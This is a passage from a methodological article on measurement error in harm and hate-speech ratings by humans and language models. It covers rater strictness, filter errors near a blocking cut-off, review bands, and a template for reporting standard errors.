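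The scores had a reliability of 0.94, enough to separate five or six levels with about four raters per comment. But each rater answered ten questions, and the model treats those answers as independent evidence. If a rater misreads a comment, all ten answers may be wrong in the same direction. The researchers also oversampled very hateful and supportive comments, which spreads the scores out and raises reliability. The same method would probably separate fewer levels in an ordinary feed.

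*VetScore* gives each annotator separate thresholds for every point on its five-point harm scale. Agreement between its veterinary annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.467. The paper attributes this to systematic differences in how people used the scale rather than to inconsistent scoring, partly because nearly all the thresholds were in the right order. That evidence is weak, since a fairly inconsistent annotator can still give higher ratings to more harmful claims on average. Having the annotators rate the same claims again would show how consistent they were.

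These statistical models usually assume that a strict rater is equally strict about everything. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this with nine language models that answered the questions from Kennedy and colleagues. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did. But their strictness also varied with the target of the comment, differing significantly from the model's usual level in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine were especially strict about comments on Muslims, for example. A single correction for each rater would leave such differences in the scores.

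A more detailed model can include them, but only if each rater has given enough ratings of each kind of content. Correcting for strictness does not remove occasion noise, which takes more ratings to reduce.

### Decisions near a cut-off

Suppose a filter blocks any response that scores 7 or higher on a ten-point scale, and its rater has a standard error of 0.78 points. A response with a lasting value of 6.0 should pass. But the rater gives whole numbers, so an impression of 6.5 or above becomes a score of 7 or higher. The 6.5 cutoff is 0.5 / 0.78, or 0.64, standard errors above the lasting value, so the filter wrongly blocks the response about 26% of the time. By symmetry, it wrongly passes a response with a lasting value of 7.0 about 26% of the time.

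| Remedy | Response at 6.0 blocked automatically | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | None |
| Second rating, and a third if the first two disagree about blocking | 17% | One or two more ratings |
| Human review of every 6 and 7 | 3% | Review of this response 71% of the time |
| Low, medium and high classes (1–3, 4–6, 7–10) | 26% | None |

A second rating helps less than people might expect, because two ratings of this response fall on opposite sides of the cut-off 39% of the time. A third rating then breaks the tie, which makes mistakes less frequent, though they are still common. One person's strictness affects all of their ratings, so it is better to have different people rate the response.

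A review band is the most effective remedy in the table. If responses rated 6 or 7 go to review, the filter automatically blocks only those rated 8 or higher. The reviewers' workload depends on how many responses fall in the band, which would be a fifth if scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10. Reviewers need more time or information than the original rater had, or their review will be no better than a second rating.

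Coarser classes don't help with this response, because the boundary between medium and high is still between 6 and 7. They do help in reports, because with fewer boundaries, fewer responses lie close to one. If lasting values are spread evenly over the scale, about 18% of responses will change class on a second scoring, while about two-thirds will change their ten-point score. But a response that crosses a boundary appears to have changed a lot, because it moves from "medium" to "high" instead of from 6 to 7.

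An evaluator who moves from single scores to adjusted averages also needs to recalculate the cut-off. In *VetScore*, a claim that a typical annotator would score 4 or higher half the time has an adjusted score of 3.43, because low scores can pull an average down further than a 5 can pull it up. Keeping the cut-off at 4 would have let a greater number of dangerous claims through.

The way people choose a cut-off also matters. In another study by Landy and colleagues, participants considered six scenarios in which someone directly kills one person. Some were asked whether this would be right if it saved 50 others, and they approved in 4.02 scenarios on average. Others stated the minimum number of lives that would justify it, and their answers implied approval in 5.55 scenarios. A committee that sets a blocking score in the abstract should therefore check it against real responses that score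 close to it.

### A reporting template

Readers can judge small differences between harm scores if a report includes the following details. The example entries are invented.

| Detail | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scale | Whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is most harmful |
| Number of raters | 12 per response, all adults in the United States, each with a separate random order |
| Repeats | The same 12 people rescored 40 responses after two weeks |
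| Standard error of one score | 0.8 points on the retest, or 1.5 points including differences between raters |
| Standard error of a panel mean | 0.43 points (1.5 / √12) |
| Smallest detectable difference | 2.2 points between two scores from one rater, or 1.2 points between the means of separate panels |
| Decimals | None for single scores, one for panel means |

If no rater scored the same item twice, the report should list repeats as "none" and give only the standard error that includes differences between raters. Reports based on comparisons should give the number of judgements per response and how the evaluator turned them into scores, instead of the scale.

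A simple rule is to round to the place of the standard error's first non-zero digit. The rounding step is then never wider than the standard error, so rounding adds little error. On a 0-to-100 scale, a standard error of 4 points justifies whole numbers, and one of 11 points justifies only multiples of 10. In the example above, the 12 raters' scores add up to 74, so the mean is 6.1667, and the report should give it as 6.2.
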